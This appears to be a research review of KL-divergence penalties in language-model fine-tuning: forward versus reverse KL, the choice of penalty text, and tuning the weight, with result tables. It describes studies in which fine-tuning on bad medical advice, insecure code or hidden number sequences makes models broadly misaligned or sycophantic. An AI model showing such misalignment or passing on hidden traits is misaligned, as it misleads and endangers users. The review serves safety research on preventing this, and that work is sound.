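Researchers often describe forward KL as mode-covering and reverse KL as mode-seeking. A mode is a peak in a distribution, such as a kind of reply that an assistant gives often. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that forward KL penalises a model wherever the target has probability and the model has little, so the model spreads its probability to cover every peak. It adds that reverse KL penalises the model only where the model itself puts probability, so the model can concentrate on one peak and leave the others uncovered.

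The terms fit best when a model isn't flexible enough to match its target. But at a single position, a language model can match the original exactly, which makes both penalties zero. The more useful distinction between the two penalties is which departures from the original each one penalizes most.

Suppose the original assistant answered a certain request with a bare refusal half the time and with a refusal that suggested a helpline the other half. After fine-tuning, the helpline version appears once in a thousand replies. Measured over these two kinds of reply, forward KL is 2.76 and reverse KL is 0.69. Suppose instead that the original assistant complied once in a thousand times and the fine-tuned model complies half the time. Forward KL is then 0.69 and reverse KL is 2.76.

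Forward KL thus penalizes losing an old behavior more than gaining a new one, and reverse KL does the opposite. Because probabilities sum to one, a new behavior always takes probability from old ones, but it may take a little from each or eliminate one.

### Which direction the studies use

Elcock et al. and Riemer et al. both write the penalty as reverse KL. The extra term that Khayrallah et al. used in machine translation amounts to forward KL, and so does the penalty that *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* uses as a baseline. Kaczér et al. write $D_{KL}(\theta,\theta_0)$, which could mean either direction.

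The KL direction is also easy to get wrong in code. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* switched the KL in an earlier method, SDFT, from reverse to forward when comparing against it, because of a known issue in the released implementation.

Reverse KL is convenient in RLHF because training already produces the samples it needs. This advantage doesn't apply in SFT when both models' full next-token distributions are in memory, because forward and reverse KL then take the same work to compute.

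Riemer and colleagues offer a theoretical argument involving reverse KL. They treat the penalty as an upper bound on how much information about the prompt the model retains. They argue that lowering the penalty should therefore teach the model to ignore accidental features of the prompt, such as phrasing, and might even help it learn the new task. But the standard bound compares the model with a distribution that is the same for every prompt, whereas the original assistant's distribution changes with the prompt. An assistant that fine-tuning has not changed has a penalty of zero, yet its answers still depend on the prompt. The argument therefore gives little reason to prefer reverse KL here.

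### Evidence from training objectives

Several experiments compare forward and reverse KL as the main training objective, where the target is a distribution the model should learn. They provide only indirect evidence about the penalty, because its target is the model as it was before fine-tuning.

SFT amounts to minimizing forward KL toward the dataset's answers. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ amounts to minimizing reverse KL toward a reweighted version of the original model, in which each answer's probability is multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\lambda)$ and rescaled. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT in Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they used this correspondence to study why. One might expect SFT to forget less, because forward KL is usually described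 as mode-covering and so should keep the original model's peaks.

Chen and colleagues built a toy version of the problem out of bell curves. One peak stood for prior knowledge and another for the new task. They measured forgetting as the loss of overlap with the old peak once the overlap with the new one had risen by 0.9. When the model was a single bell curve, forward KL caused less forgetting, as is usually expected. The overlap with the old peak fell by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL. When the model had two bell curves, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL moved the spare curve onto the new task and left the old one largely intact. They think the two-curve case is closer to a language model.

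In the simulation, training with forward KL used samples from the new peak, while training with reverse KL used samples from the model itself. Because the source of the data changed along with the direction, the result doesn't show that a reverse KL penalty protects an assistant better. When Chen and colleagues removed the penalty toward the original model from their reinforcement learning runs, the trade-off between learning and forgetting stayed about the same, except for Llama models learning to follow instructions. They attribute the lower forgetting to the model's own samples rather than the penalty.

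Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analysed the same two-peaked setting mathematically. Let $w$ be the share of probability that the model gives to old behaviour. In the simplest case, where old and new behaviour never overlap, forward KL on new data alone is

$$\log\frac{1}{1-w}+\text{(error within the new behaviour)}.$$

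This increases with $w$, so training drives the old share to zero however well the model knew the old behaviour. For reverse KL they used a different target, one that keeps a share $a$ of old behaviour. The part of the loss that depends on the shares is then

$$w\log\frac{w}{a}+(1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-a},$$

plus the errors within each behaviour, and if the model has both behaviours right the minimum is at $w=a$. They also showed that when the peaks are bell curves, reverse KL barely shifts an old peak that is already correct, with a disturbance that shrinks exponentially as the peaks move apart.

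Most of the contrast between forward and reverse KL comes from the targets, because the old behaviour survives when the target includes it. The same paper gives the formula for forward KL toward the mixed target, which also has its minimum at $w=a$. Reverse KL toward the new behaviour alone would be infinite for any $w$ above zero, so minimising it would also erase the old behaviour.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan confirm this for forward KL by mixing old samples into the training data. If old samples make up a tenth of the data, the optimum keeps a tenth of the old behaviour. A forward KL penalty works similarly, but only on the penalty text, where a share $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the softened label at each position comes from the original assistant.

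*Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* compared forward and reverse KL while keeping the rest of the set-up fixed. Its method trains a model, on the tokens of the dataset's answers, to match a slowly updated copy of itself that has the correct answer in its prompt. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, accuracy on questions about news from after its training cutoff rose from 1.50% to 38.00% with forward KL but only to 11.00% with reverse KL. On tool use, accuracy rose from 34.02% to 66.30% with forward KL and to 55.67% with reverse KL. Repeated forward KL runs on tool use varied by less than a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than ten points.

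The gradients above suggest why. A model that has not learned a fact gives almost no probability to the tokens that state it, and reverse KL barely raises the probability of such tokens. For the same reason, a reverse KL penalty would not restore a lost refusal. But the result does not imply that the penalty would stop a model from learning new facts, because the model learns them from the cross-entropy term in the penalised loss, which strongly raises the probability of improbable target tokens.

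The closest experiment to a direct comparison comes from unlearning, which trains a model to stop revealing particular knowledge. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng et al., 2026) trained models to refuse questions about a few invented authors and to keep answering questions about the others. The model wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy from the start of this training supplied the target distributions. The frozen copy had an extra instruction to refuse questions about the authors to be forgotten. It had no extra instruction for the remaining authors, so that part of the loss (the retain term) was in effect a KL penalty toward the starting model. The experiment switched the KL direction separately for each part of the loss. The table shows how closely the answers about the remaining authors matched the reference answers, with 1 being a perfect match.

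| Model | Direction of the forgetting term | Forward KL in the retain term | Reverse KL in the retain term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | forward | 0.941 | 0.952 |
| Llama2-7B | reverse | 0.824 | 0.938 |
| Qwen3-8B | forward | 0.691 | 0.686 |
| Qwen3-8B | reverse | 0.679 | 0.676 |

Three of the four rows show almost no difference, and Pang and colleagues conclude that the direction has little impact. Reverse KL does much better in the remaining row, which may be noise or specific to that combination. Including the retain term clearly mattered more than its direction, since removing it, with reverse KL for forgetting, lowered the score to 0.738 for Llama2-7B and to 0.005 for Qwen3-8B.

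The direction did matter for forgetting when the frozen copy gave strong guidance only on the first few tokens of an answer. Llama2-7B's answers about the forgotten authors were meant to score low on matching the reference, and they scored 0.04 with forward KL but 0.74 with reverse KL. Qwen3-8B scored 0.003 with forward KL and 0.55 with reverse KL. Pang and colleagues attribute this to the gradient of forward KL, which fits the table of pushes on the refusal opening. Either direction worked when the frozen copy gave strong guidance against the factual answer throughout.

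These experiments tested memory for invented authors, on text the model itself wrote. A limited search found no experiment that fine-tunes the same assistant with each KL direction as an SFT penalty and then tests its refusals or values. Such an experiment would have to tune $\lambda$ separately for each direction, because either one can be the stricter penalty at equal weights.

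## The text on which the penalty is measured

The direction of the KL determines how much a difference counts at a given position. The penalty covers only the positions in the text the developer chooses, which can be the task examples themselves, a separate set of prompts with stored answers, or answers that the original assistant writes.

### The task examples

Kaczér and colleagues measure the penalty on the task examples, which requires no new data. But as explained in the first section, a penalty measured on algebra solutions can protect refusals only through the shared weights.

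This choice also makes the penalty conflict directly with the task loss, because both terms act on the same distributions. The optima in the previous section show that the penalty mostly limits increases in the probability of tokens that were unlikely under the original assistant, and the new skill often depends on those tokens.

### Separate prompts with stored answers

A developer who wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests can collect such requests, with answers written by people or by another model, and compare the fine-tuned model with the original on them. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025), for instance, measures forward KL on a separate set of safety examples. The penalty then covers the behaviour the developer wants to keep, provided the developer can identify it in advance.

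A penalty measured on separate text takes more compute per token than one measured on the task examples, because the model in training also has to run forward and backward on that text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, limit the extra compute by making each batch of penalty text a quarter of the size of the task batch. If the texts are equally long and a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, the penalty then adds the same compute per step as one measured on the task examples.

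When the task prompts and penalty prompts differ, the task loss and the KL penalty act on different output distributions. A flexible enough model could learn the task fully without changing its replies to the penalty prompts. Any conflict between the two terms arises because the same weights produce both sets of replies.

The developer could also add the same examples to the training data and apply the ordinary cross-entropy loss to them, but this trains the model toward the stored answers rather than the original assistant's probabilities. Suppose the original assistant opens its reply to a harmful request with "I" with probability 0.9, as in the earlier examples, and with "Sorry" with probability 0.05, and the stored answer opens with "Sorry". At the first training step, the KL penalty has zero gradient, but the cross-entropy gradient pushes the logit of "Sorry" up by 0.95 and that of "I"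 down by 0.9. Cross-entropy therefore teaches the model to refuse in the stored answer's words, whereas the KL penalty would resist that change along with any other.

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Generalization*, compared the two uses of the same examples. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on harmful medical advice. Such training tends to cause emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers. To protect against this, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, 221 of them unique. Another language model graded the model's answers from 0 to 100. The original Qwen3-8B never scored below 80, so they counted any answer below 80 as misaligned. The task was to give bad medical advice, and a good method would let the model learn this while keeping its answers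 to general questions aligned.

Adding the examples to the training data slightly lowered general alignment. Giving the examples more weight raised alignment, but the model then learned less of the task. A reverse KL penalty on the same examples gave a better trade-off between alignment and task learning than either approach. Only direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did about as well. No method removed the trade-off, and repeated runs of each method gave similar results.

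In their other experiment, on sycophancy, they trained Gemma-2b-it, a small model from Google, to find greatest common divisors. In some examples the user proposed an answer and asked for confirmation. The proposed answer was always right, so the assistant always agreed. After training, the model also agreed more often with wrong answers, including on capital cities and medical questions, even when it gave the right answer if asked directly. They measured the penalty on conversations in which the assistant corrected a user about a capital city.

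In the sycophancy test, the KL penalty again looked promising, as did a penalty on changes in the model's internal activations. Gradient projection, which removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient on the protective examples, gave the best single result. But over six training runs, the 95% confidence intervals were wide for every method and for plain fine-tuning. The test is therefore weak evidence for any ranking, and the main evidence for the KL penalty is the medical experiment.

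### Why the KL penalty did better than added data

A reader of the post asked why KL and added data differed so much, since they should be nearly equivalent if the model itself had written the answers. A co-author replied that the model had not written them, which probably explained the difference. Cross-entropy taught the model the particular patterns of the stored answers, while the KL penalty kept its predictions on those answers close to the original model's. The co-author also acknowledged that some of the stored answers were not very good. They were the preferred answers from a dataset of preference pairs, and some were better than the rejected ones but still poor. The KL penalty does not teach the model to give such answers.

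Azarbal and colleagues did not test this explanation, but Marek and colleagues ran a similar comparison on general knowledge. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and tracked its average accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. They measured the penalty either on text the model had written or on text from the training data of OLMo 3, a different model. Forward KL almost eliminated forgetting with both kinds of text. Cross-entropy on the OLMo 3 text caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without any protection. These results fit the explanation, although the experiment did not measure refusals or values.

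Results from Kaczér and colleagues fit it less well. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four sets of harmful examples and mixed in 5% ordinary instructions, about 270 examples. One version kept the stored answers to these instructions, and another used new answers that the original model wrote to prompts from the same collection. Averaged over the four sets, the share of misaligned answers to general questions was 18.8% with no protection, 2.2% with the stored answers and 1.9% with the model's own. Compared with the stored answers, the model's own mainly helped coherence, lowering the share of incoherent answers from 18.5% to 14.5%.

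So a few hundred stored answers from another source can work well even with plain cross-entropy. These are single runs, and the two groups used different models and different thresholds for misalignment. Still, the quality and variety of the examples probably explain part of the failure Azarbal and colleagues saw. They got better results from added data when they switched to a more diverse safety dataset.

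### Answers written by the original assistant

When the original assistant generates the text used for the penalty, cross-entropy on that text has the same gradient on average as forward KL, because the two differ only by the original's entropy, which is constant during training. A developer can therefore sample answers from the original once, add them to the training data, and approximate the KL penalty without keeping the original model in memory.

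The approximation is noisy. If the original assistant opens with "I" with probability 0.9, then at the first training step nine samples in ten push the logit of "I" up by 0.1, and the tenth pushes it down by 0.9. These pushes average to zero, while the full KL gives zero for every sample. Marek and colleagues attribute the somewhat better results of KL on self-written text to this difference in noise.

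The developer still has to choose the prompts. Reusing the task prompts brings back the conflict with the task, because the model must then learn two different answers to the same question. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, measured how much this hurts OLMo-1B, a small model with no chat training. They trained it on math problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school-level math questions, and on skills it already had, such as common-sense reasoning.

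| Text added to the math training | Average on older skills | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No training at all | 29.50 | 1.59 |
| Nothing added | 23.55 | 29.49 |
| The model's own answers to the math prompts | 25.05 | 19.71 |
| A sample of its pretraining data | 24.73 | 15.09 |
| Text the model wrote from an empty prompt | 27.38 | 26.00 |

All three kinds of added text matched the math dataset in size. With half as much text from the empty prompt, the scores rose to 28.24 and 29.34, so the model kept most of its older skills with almost no loss in task performance.

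The original OLMo-1B solved fewer than 2% of the GSM8K questions, so nearly all its own answers to the math prompts would have been wrong. The conflict was milder for a stronger model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which already answered 41.6% of medical questions correctly. Medical training raised this to 48.1% on its own and to 46.9% with the model's own answers to the same prompts added.

An empty prompt contains only the token that marks the beginning of a text. Using one avoids the conflict and the need to collect prompts, but it may be a poor way to protect an assistant's character. When Marek and colleagues sampled from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with an empty prompt, the model produced the title of a clinical trial, a passage about Cinderella and the opening lines of a Python program. These resemble the documents used in pretraining, before the model was trained as an assistant. If such text contains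 no users and no harmful requests, a penalty on it affects refusals only through the shared weights, as a penalty on algebra solutions does.

In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model write and answer safety-related prompts. These examples made up a tenth of the training data, and the loss was ordinary cross-entropy. For comparison, they used the public safety datasets AEGIS and BeaverTails in the same proportion. The table shows the percentage of unsafe replies to harmful prompts, averaged over five fine-tuning tasks.

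| Model | No safety data | AEGIS | BeaverTails | Model's own examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

The model's own examples did best in three of the four cases, while BeaverTails made three of the models much less safe than training with no safety data. Because OLMo 2's developers published its original safety data, Fang and colleagues could also add that data back, which gave 0.60%, about the same as the model's own examples.

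Some of this gain would not carry over to a KL penalty toward the original assistant, because the penalty would preserve the assistant's unsafe answers too. Fang and colleagues used a separate model to find unsafe answers among the examples, rewrote them, and made up to half of the safety data from the rewritten answers. They found that this worked better than leaving the unsafe answers out, and that it can make a model safer than it was originally.

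### Mismatch between the penalty text and the behaviour to protect

In the sycophancy experiment, Azarbal and colleagues found that protective examples reduced sycophancy on greatest common divisors only when the examples were also about greatest common divisors. They describe the wider pattern, in which similarity of subject predicts success, as anecdotal.

In a toy version of the experiment, a Gemma model learned to name a colour from the position of a point and a trigger word. The words came from seven categories, such as foods, animals and positive emotions. Retraining the model on words for positive emotions with the colours swapped reduced its accuracy on every other category to zero. Adding one word from another category to the retraining data mostly restored accuracy only on that word. With five words from one category, accuracy usually recovered on other categories too. Negative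 emotions recovered slowly, and adding them rarely helped other categories, whereas a single random string restored much of the accuracy on other random strings. So the behaviour closest to the new training was the hardest to protect. The experiment used added data and no KL penalty, so it shows how protection spreads between subjects but not how far a penalty would spread it.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse this mismatch mathematically. Their loss is the task's cross-entropy plus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy on stored safety answers, with no frozen model. The developer lacks the original safety data and uses a stand-in. Let $q_s$ be the distribution of the original safety prompts and $a_s$ that of their answers, and let $q$ and $a$ be the same for the stand-in. The safety gap $G$ is how far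 the trained model's cross-entropy on the original safety data exceeds the lowest possible value. With the constants from their proof, the bound is

$$G \le \frac{2C}{\lambda} + 2C\left(\|q-q_s\|_1 + \mathbb{E}\,\|a-a_s\|_1\right) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}(a_s\,\|\,a).$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute differences between two distributions, and the averages run over the original safety prompts. $C$ is the largest value that $-\log p_\theta$ takes on any answer. (The paper's stated assumption limits log-probabilities from above, which is no restriction, but the proof needs this limit from below.)

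A larger $\lambda$ shrinks only the first term. The other terms depend on how much the stand-in prompts and answers differ from the originals, so raising $\lambda$ can't compensate for unsuitable text.

The bound is too loose to give a numerical guarantee. $G$ can never exceed $C$, but if the two sets have no prompt in common, the prompt term alone is $4C$. That term counts a reworded prompt as entirely different from the original, although a language model would usually respond similarly to both.

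The bound also applies to the KL penalty when the original assistant writes the stand-in answers, because cross-entropy then differs from forward KL only by a constant. Fang and colleagues apply it this way to data the assistant wrote itself. The answer terms then measure how far the assistant's replies are from those in its own safety training. Fang and colleagues argue that this distance is negligible, though their filter found some unsafe replies, typically in less than 10% of examples. The bound does not cover reverse KL, or forward KL measured on answers from another source.

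A companion result limits the cost to the task. If $a_f$ is the distribution of the task's answers, the trained model's excess cross-entropy on the task is at most

$$\lambda \sum_{x} q(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(a(x)\,\|\,a_f(x)\big),$$

where the sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data. With no shared prompts, the bound on the cost is zero. The proof assumes that the model can give the task's answers on task prompts and the safety answers everywhere else, and a small model may not have room for both. Marek and colleagues pretrained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it could not learn more Spanish without losing English. A model of the same size with only 20 tokens per parameter could.

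Chen, Shen and colleagues tested both results on Llama-2-7B. They first trained it on Orca, a set of general instructions with answers by GPT-4, then fine-tuned it on other tasks using different substitutes for Orca. Two of the substitutes had the same prompts, but one had answers by GPT-4 and the other had answers by an older OpenAI model. The one with GPT-4 answers preserved the fit to Orca better. Task performance suffered least for code editing, whose prompts have little in common with Orca's. These experiments measure "safety" as cross-entropy on general instructions, so they support the predicted pattern but not a claim about refusals.

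### Confining a change to one domain

In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration of what well-chosen penalty text can do. They wanted a model that gives bad medical advice but otherwise behaves normally, in order to study why fine-tuning usually produces broad misalignment instead. To create the penalty text, they gave GPT-4o each medical question with its good and bad answers and asked for a parallel example in another domain, such as finance. They then minimised the KL divergence from the original chat model on a mixture of the good and bad answers in these examples.

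Bad answers are useful as penalty text, although they would be harmful as added training data. The penalty compares the two models' predictions along a piece of bad financial advice and increases when the fine-tuned model assigns the next bad token a higher probability than the original did. It therefore penalizes the change that would otherwise spread from medicine to finance.

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
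|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | about 60% | about 40% |
| Diluted 1:12 with good advice in other domains | under 5% | 0% |
| With the KL penalty on other domains | up to 65% | 0% |

Diluting the bad medical advice with other data did not work at any ratio. When the advice made up a sixth of the data, the model still became broadly misaligned, and when it made up less, the model hardly learned it. Azarbal and colleagues cite this result as independent support for their finding that a KL penalty works better than adding data.

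With a smaller $\lambda$, some models gave 0% misaligned answers to the general questions, but misaligned answers appeared once the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned weights. These models had learned the broad misalignment, and the penalty had only kept it too weak to show in their answers before scaling. With a larger $\lambda$, scaling up the weights no longer produced misaligned answers.

The behaviour also stayed narrow only while the penalty was applied. When Soligo, Turner and colleagues removed it and continued training on the bad medical advice, the models became broadly misaligned again. This happened both with LoRA adapters and with a steering vector, a single trained vector added to the model's internal activations. The post doesn't give the number of training steps, but Kaczér and colleagues, citing a 2026 paper by Soligo and colleagues, describe the training required as minimal.

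The researchers' explanation is that training finds general misalignment more easily than narrow misalignment. The general solution fitted the medical data better than the narrow one and changed the weights less. It also moved the model about twice as far from the original in KL, on medical questions as well as general ones. A penalty on the medical examples alone would therefore also favour the narrow solution to some extent, though it would make the medical advice harder to learn.

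A developer who continues training on the same kind of data would have to keep the penalty throughout, and cannot make others who fine-tune the released weights use it. The experiment does not show whether later training on harmless data would bring back the broad misalignment, because training continued on bad medical advice after the penalty was removed.

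## Choosing the penalty weight

The penalty weight $\lambda$ determines how much the cross-entropy must fall to justify a given increase in KL from the original assistant. At the minimum of the penalised loss, no small change in the model's weights can lower the cross-entropy by more than $\lambda$ times the KL it adds. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and both terms averaged over tokens, a change that adds 0.01 of KL lowers the penalised loss only if it reduces the cross-entropy by more than 0.001.

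A developer can also fix the KL and let the price follow. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, minimise the task loss subject to a limit on the forward KL from the original model, measured on general prompts. For small changes they replace the task loss with a straight slope $g$ (its gradient at the original weights) and the KL with the quadratic form $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta^{\top}F\,\Delta\theta$. The best direction is then $-F^{-1}g$ whatever the limit, and the limit only decides how far the model goes. The same algebra with a penalty in place of the limit gives

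$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}F^{-1}g,\qquad \text{task gain} = \frac{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}{\lambda},\qquad \mathrm{KL} = \frac{g^{\top}F^{-1}g}{2\lambda^2}.$$

Tripling $\lambda$ cuts the task gain to a third and the KL to a ninth. Because the KL falls faster than the task gain, a useful middle range of $\lambda$ can exist. This approximation fails for small $\lambda$, when the model moves far from the original.

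### Why a value does not carry over between papers

In these formulas $g$ depends on the dataset and $F$ on the penalty text, so the same $\lambda$ produces a different KL when the dataset or the penalty text changes. A penalty on separate text also conflicts less with the task, so a developer can usually use a larger weight. As earlier sections showed, either KL direction can be stricter at the same $\lambda$, and changing the averaging method can change the penalty several hundredfold.

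The learning rate and the length of training matter because the penalty starts at zero and grows as the model moves. Take a single weight that the task pushes with a constant force $g$, and a penalty of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda F \Delta^2$. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the weight has moved by

$$\Delta_t = \frac{g}{\lambda F}\left[1-(1-\eta\lambda F)^t\right].$$

While $\eta\lambda F t$ is well below 1, this distance is close to $\eta g t$, its value without any penalty. A short run with a low learning rate may therefore end before the penalty has much effect. Doubling the learning rate or the number of steps halves the $\lambda$ at which the penalty begins to matter. Optimisers such as AdamW rescale the gradients, so the formula is only a rough guide for real runs.

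Two penalties with the same weight can still differ in how they compute the KL. Du and colleagues and Kaczér and colleagues both use $\lambda = 0.1$, but Du and colleagues apply it to a single-token estimate of the KL, while Kaczér and colleagues apply it to the KL between the two models' full distributions.

### A sweep over four datasets

Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter for one epoch on 5,400 examples from one of four datasets, and measured the KL on those same examples. The answers in the Code dataset contain security vulnerabilities, with no hint of them in comments or variable names. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the Legal, Medical and Security datasets, which pair innocent questions with subtly harmful answers.

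Each model then answered 24 general questions (eight questions in three formats) and 30 held-out questions from its own domain. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Misaligned answers to the general questions indicate emergent misalignment, while those to the domain questions measure task learning, because they are what the dataset teaches. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

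| λ | Medical: general | Medical: in domain | Code: general | Code: in domain | Legal: general | Legal: in domain | Security: general | Security: in domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 2.96 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 1.90 |
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 | 4.01 | 51.60 | 25.29 | 22.73 | 26.25 | 16.83 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 1.08 | 52.50 | 23.50 | 22.10 | 19.62 | 16.70 |
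| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 0.54 | 50.23 | 18.38 | 19.57 | 13.79 | 15.13 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 0.38 | 25.69 | 2.96 | 9.20 | 2.04 | 6.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 0.04 | 7.46 | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 3.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.04 | 5.68 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 2.67 |

At $\lambda = 0.3$ and above, the penalty removes nearly all the general misalignment and most of the task learning in every dataset. The effect of lower weights varies by dataset. A weight of 0.01 removes 73% of the general misalignment in Code but only 7% in Legal. A weight of 0.03 removes 87% in Code, about half in Medical and Security, and 27% in Legal.

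For Code, a developer could use a weight of 0.01 to 0.03 and lose almost no task learning. In the other three datasets, the largest single drop in general misalignment comes between 0.03 and 0.1, where task learning also begins to fall quickly. Code may be easier because it caused far less general misalignment to begin with.

Kaczér and colleagues found no weight in their sweep that both removed at least 90% of the general misalignment and kept at least 90% of the in-domain behaviour in any dataset. They chose a weight of 0.1 for their other experiments because it removed over 90% of the misalignment and left some in-domain behaviour. It kept 69% of that behaviour in Medical and between 39% and 50% in the other datasets.

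The in-domain figures slightly understate how much low penalty weights weaken learning of the in-domain behavior. For Medical, the table shows a small rise in misaligned answers at $\lambda = 0.03$, but among coherent answers the misaligned share fell from 76% to 66%. The two figures differ because an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned, and the judge rated 32% of answers incoherent without the penalty but only 20% at $\lambda = 0.03$.

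Each number comes from a single run. The paper reports general misalignment for Legal at $\lambda = 0.1$ twice, as 2.21% in the main results and 2.96% in the sweep, so differences of less than a percentage point mean little. The researchers also had GPT-4o rejudge a subset of the settings. The ranking of methods stayed the same, but the absolute scores could shift.

For the larger Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they tested the penalty only at $\lambda = 0.1$, with the other settings unchanged.

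| Dataset | General, no penalty | General, λ = 0.1 | In domain, no penalty | In domain, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 35.42 | 2.50 | 64.33 | 37.67 |
| Code | 4.18 | 0.00 | 56.67 | 23.15 |
| Legal | 40.83 | 5.83 | 31.33 | 7.67 |
| Security | 40.83 | 2.92 | 25.33 | 6.33 |

The penalty reduced general misalignment by 86% to 100% in the 32B model, similar to the reduction in the 7B model. But the 32B model lost more of its in-domain behaviour on every dataset. It kept 59% on Medical, against 69% for the 7B model, and 25% on Security, against 39%. A weight tuned on a small model is a reasonable starting point for a larger one from the same family, but it may be too strong.

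A change of data can matter much more. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the same 7B model on number sequences written by a copy of it that a system prompt had made misaligned. The sequences contain no visible sign of misalignment, yet 29.55% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. Researchers call this transfer of traits through seemingly unrelated data subliminal learning. A KL penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ lowered the rate only to 26.29%. Raising $\lambda$ to 5.0 lowered it to 3.57%, an 88% reduction from the rate without a penalty, and task accuracy fell by up to 12.3 points across the sweep. Kaczér and colleagues got a similar reduction with a fiftieth of that weight, though the two groups may also compute or average the KL differently.

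The datasets in the Kaczér sweep all teach bad answers, which a good assistant is unlikely to give. On harmless tasks, the effect of $\lambda = 0.1$ ranged from no loss in performance to a complete failure to learn, as the section on task learning describes. The group varied the weight on a harmless task only in reinforcement learning, training Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to solve school-level math problems. Accuracy was 66.3% before training and 90.7% after training without a penalty. Weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0 gave 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%.

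### Weights that change during training

The weight can also vary over a run (or from token to token, as in the methods with a safety critic in the next section). Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, kept it constant for the first of three passes through the data and then lowered it linearly to zero. If $t$ is the fraction of training completed, the schedule is

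$$\lambda(t)=\begin{cases}\lambda_0, & t\le \tfrac13,\\[2pt] \tfrac32\,\lambda_0\,(1-t), & t>\tfrac13,\end{cases}$$

with $\lambda_0 = 1.0$. They used forward KL, summed over the answer's tokens. Before computing it they divided both models' logits by 2, which flattens the distributions and gives unlikely tokens more influence, and they multiplied the result by 4 to keep the gradients at a similar scale. Their 1.0 is therefore not comparable with the 1.0 that stopped nearly all learning in the Kaczér sweep.

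They too studied subliminal learning. They used a system prompt to instruct a model to love a certain animal, then had it write number sequences or worked solutions to GSM8K math problems. They removed examples that mentioned the animal and solutions with wrong answers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. They did this with five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the trait as the probability that the model's reply opened with the animal's name, using fifty prompts such as "What is your favorite animal?"

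On number sequences, plain fine-tuning raised this probability by 3.0 percentage points on average, while the decaying penalty limited the rise to 0.2 points. On worked solutions, the rise was 3.32 points without the penalty and 0.85 with it. GSM8K accuracy improved by 23.0 points without the penalty and 22.2 with it, so the penalty reduced the average gain only slightly.

Individual cases varied widely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 7.3 points less on GSM8K with the penalty. For Gemma-3-4B, the probability of naming a wolf rose from 3% to 57% with plain fine-tuning and to 23% with the penalty. The averages also combine increases and decreases. Training on number sequences from a Qwen2.5-3B with a preference for eagles raised the probability of "eagle" by 51 points, while training on sequences from one with a preference for elephants lowered the probability of "elephant" by 21 points.

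Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried constant weights from 0.0001 to 10. As they lowered the weight from 10, math accuracy recovered first and began to level off while the trait was still growing. This again suggests a useful middle range. Stopping training early, without a penalty, did not prevent the trait.

The timing of the penalty also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K solutions that GPT-4.1-nano had written in French. They then asked it questions in English to see whether it had learned the math without switching to French. Before training, Qwen solved 29.3% of the math problems, and a language detector classified 5.5% of its answers as French, some of them wrongly.

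| Schedule | Average weight | Answers in French (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Constant | 1 | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Constant for one pass, then falling to zero | 0.67 | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Falling throughout | 0.5 | 5.5 | 53.0 |
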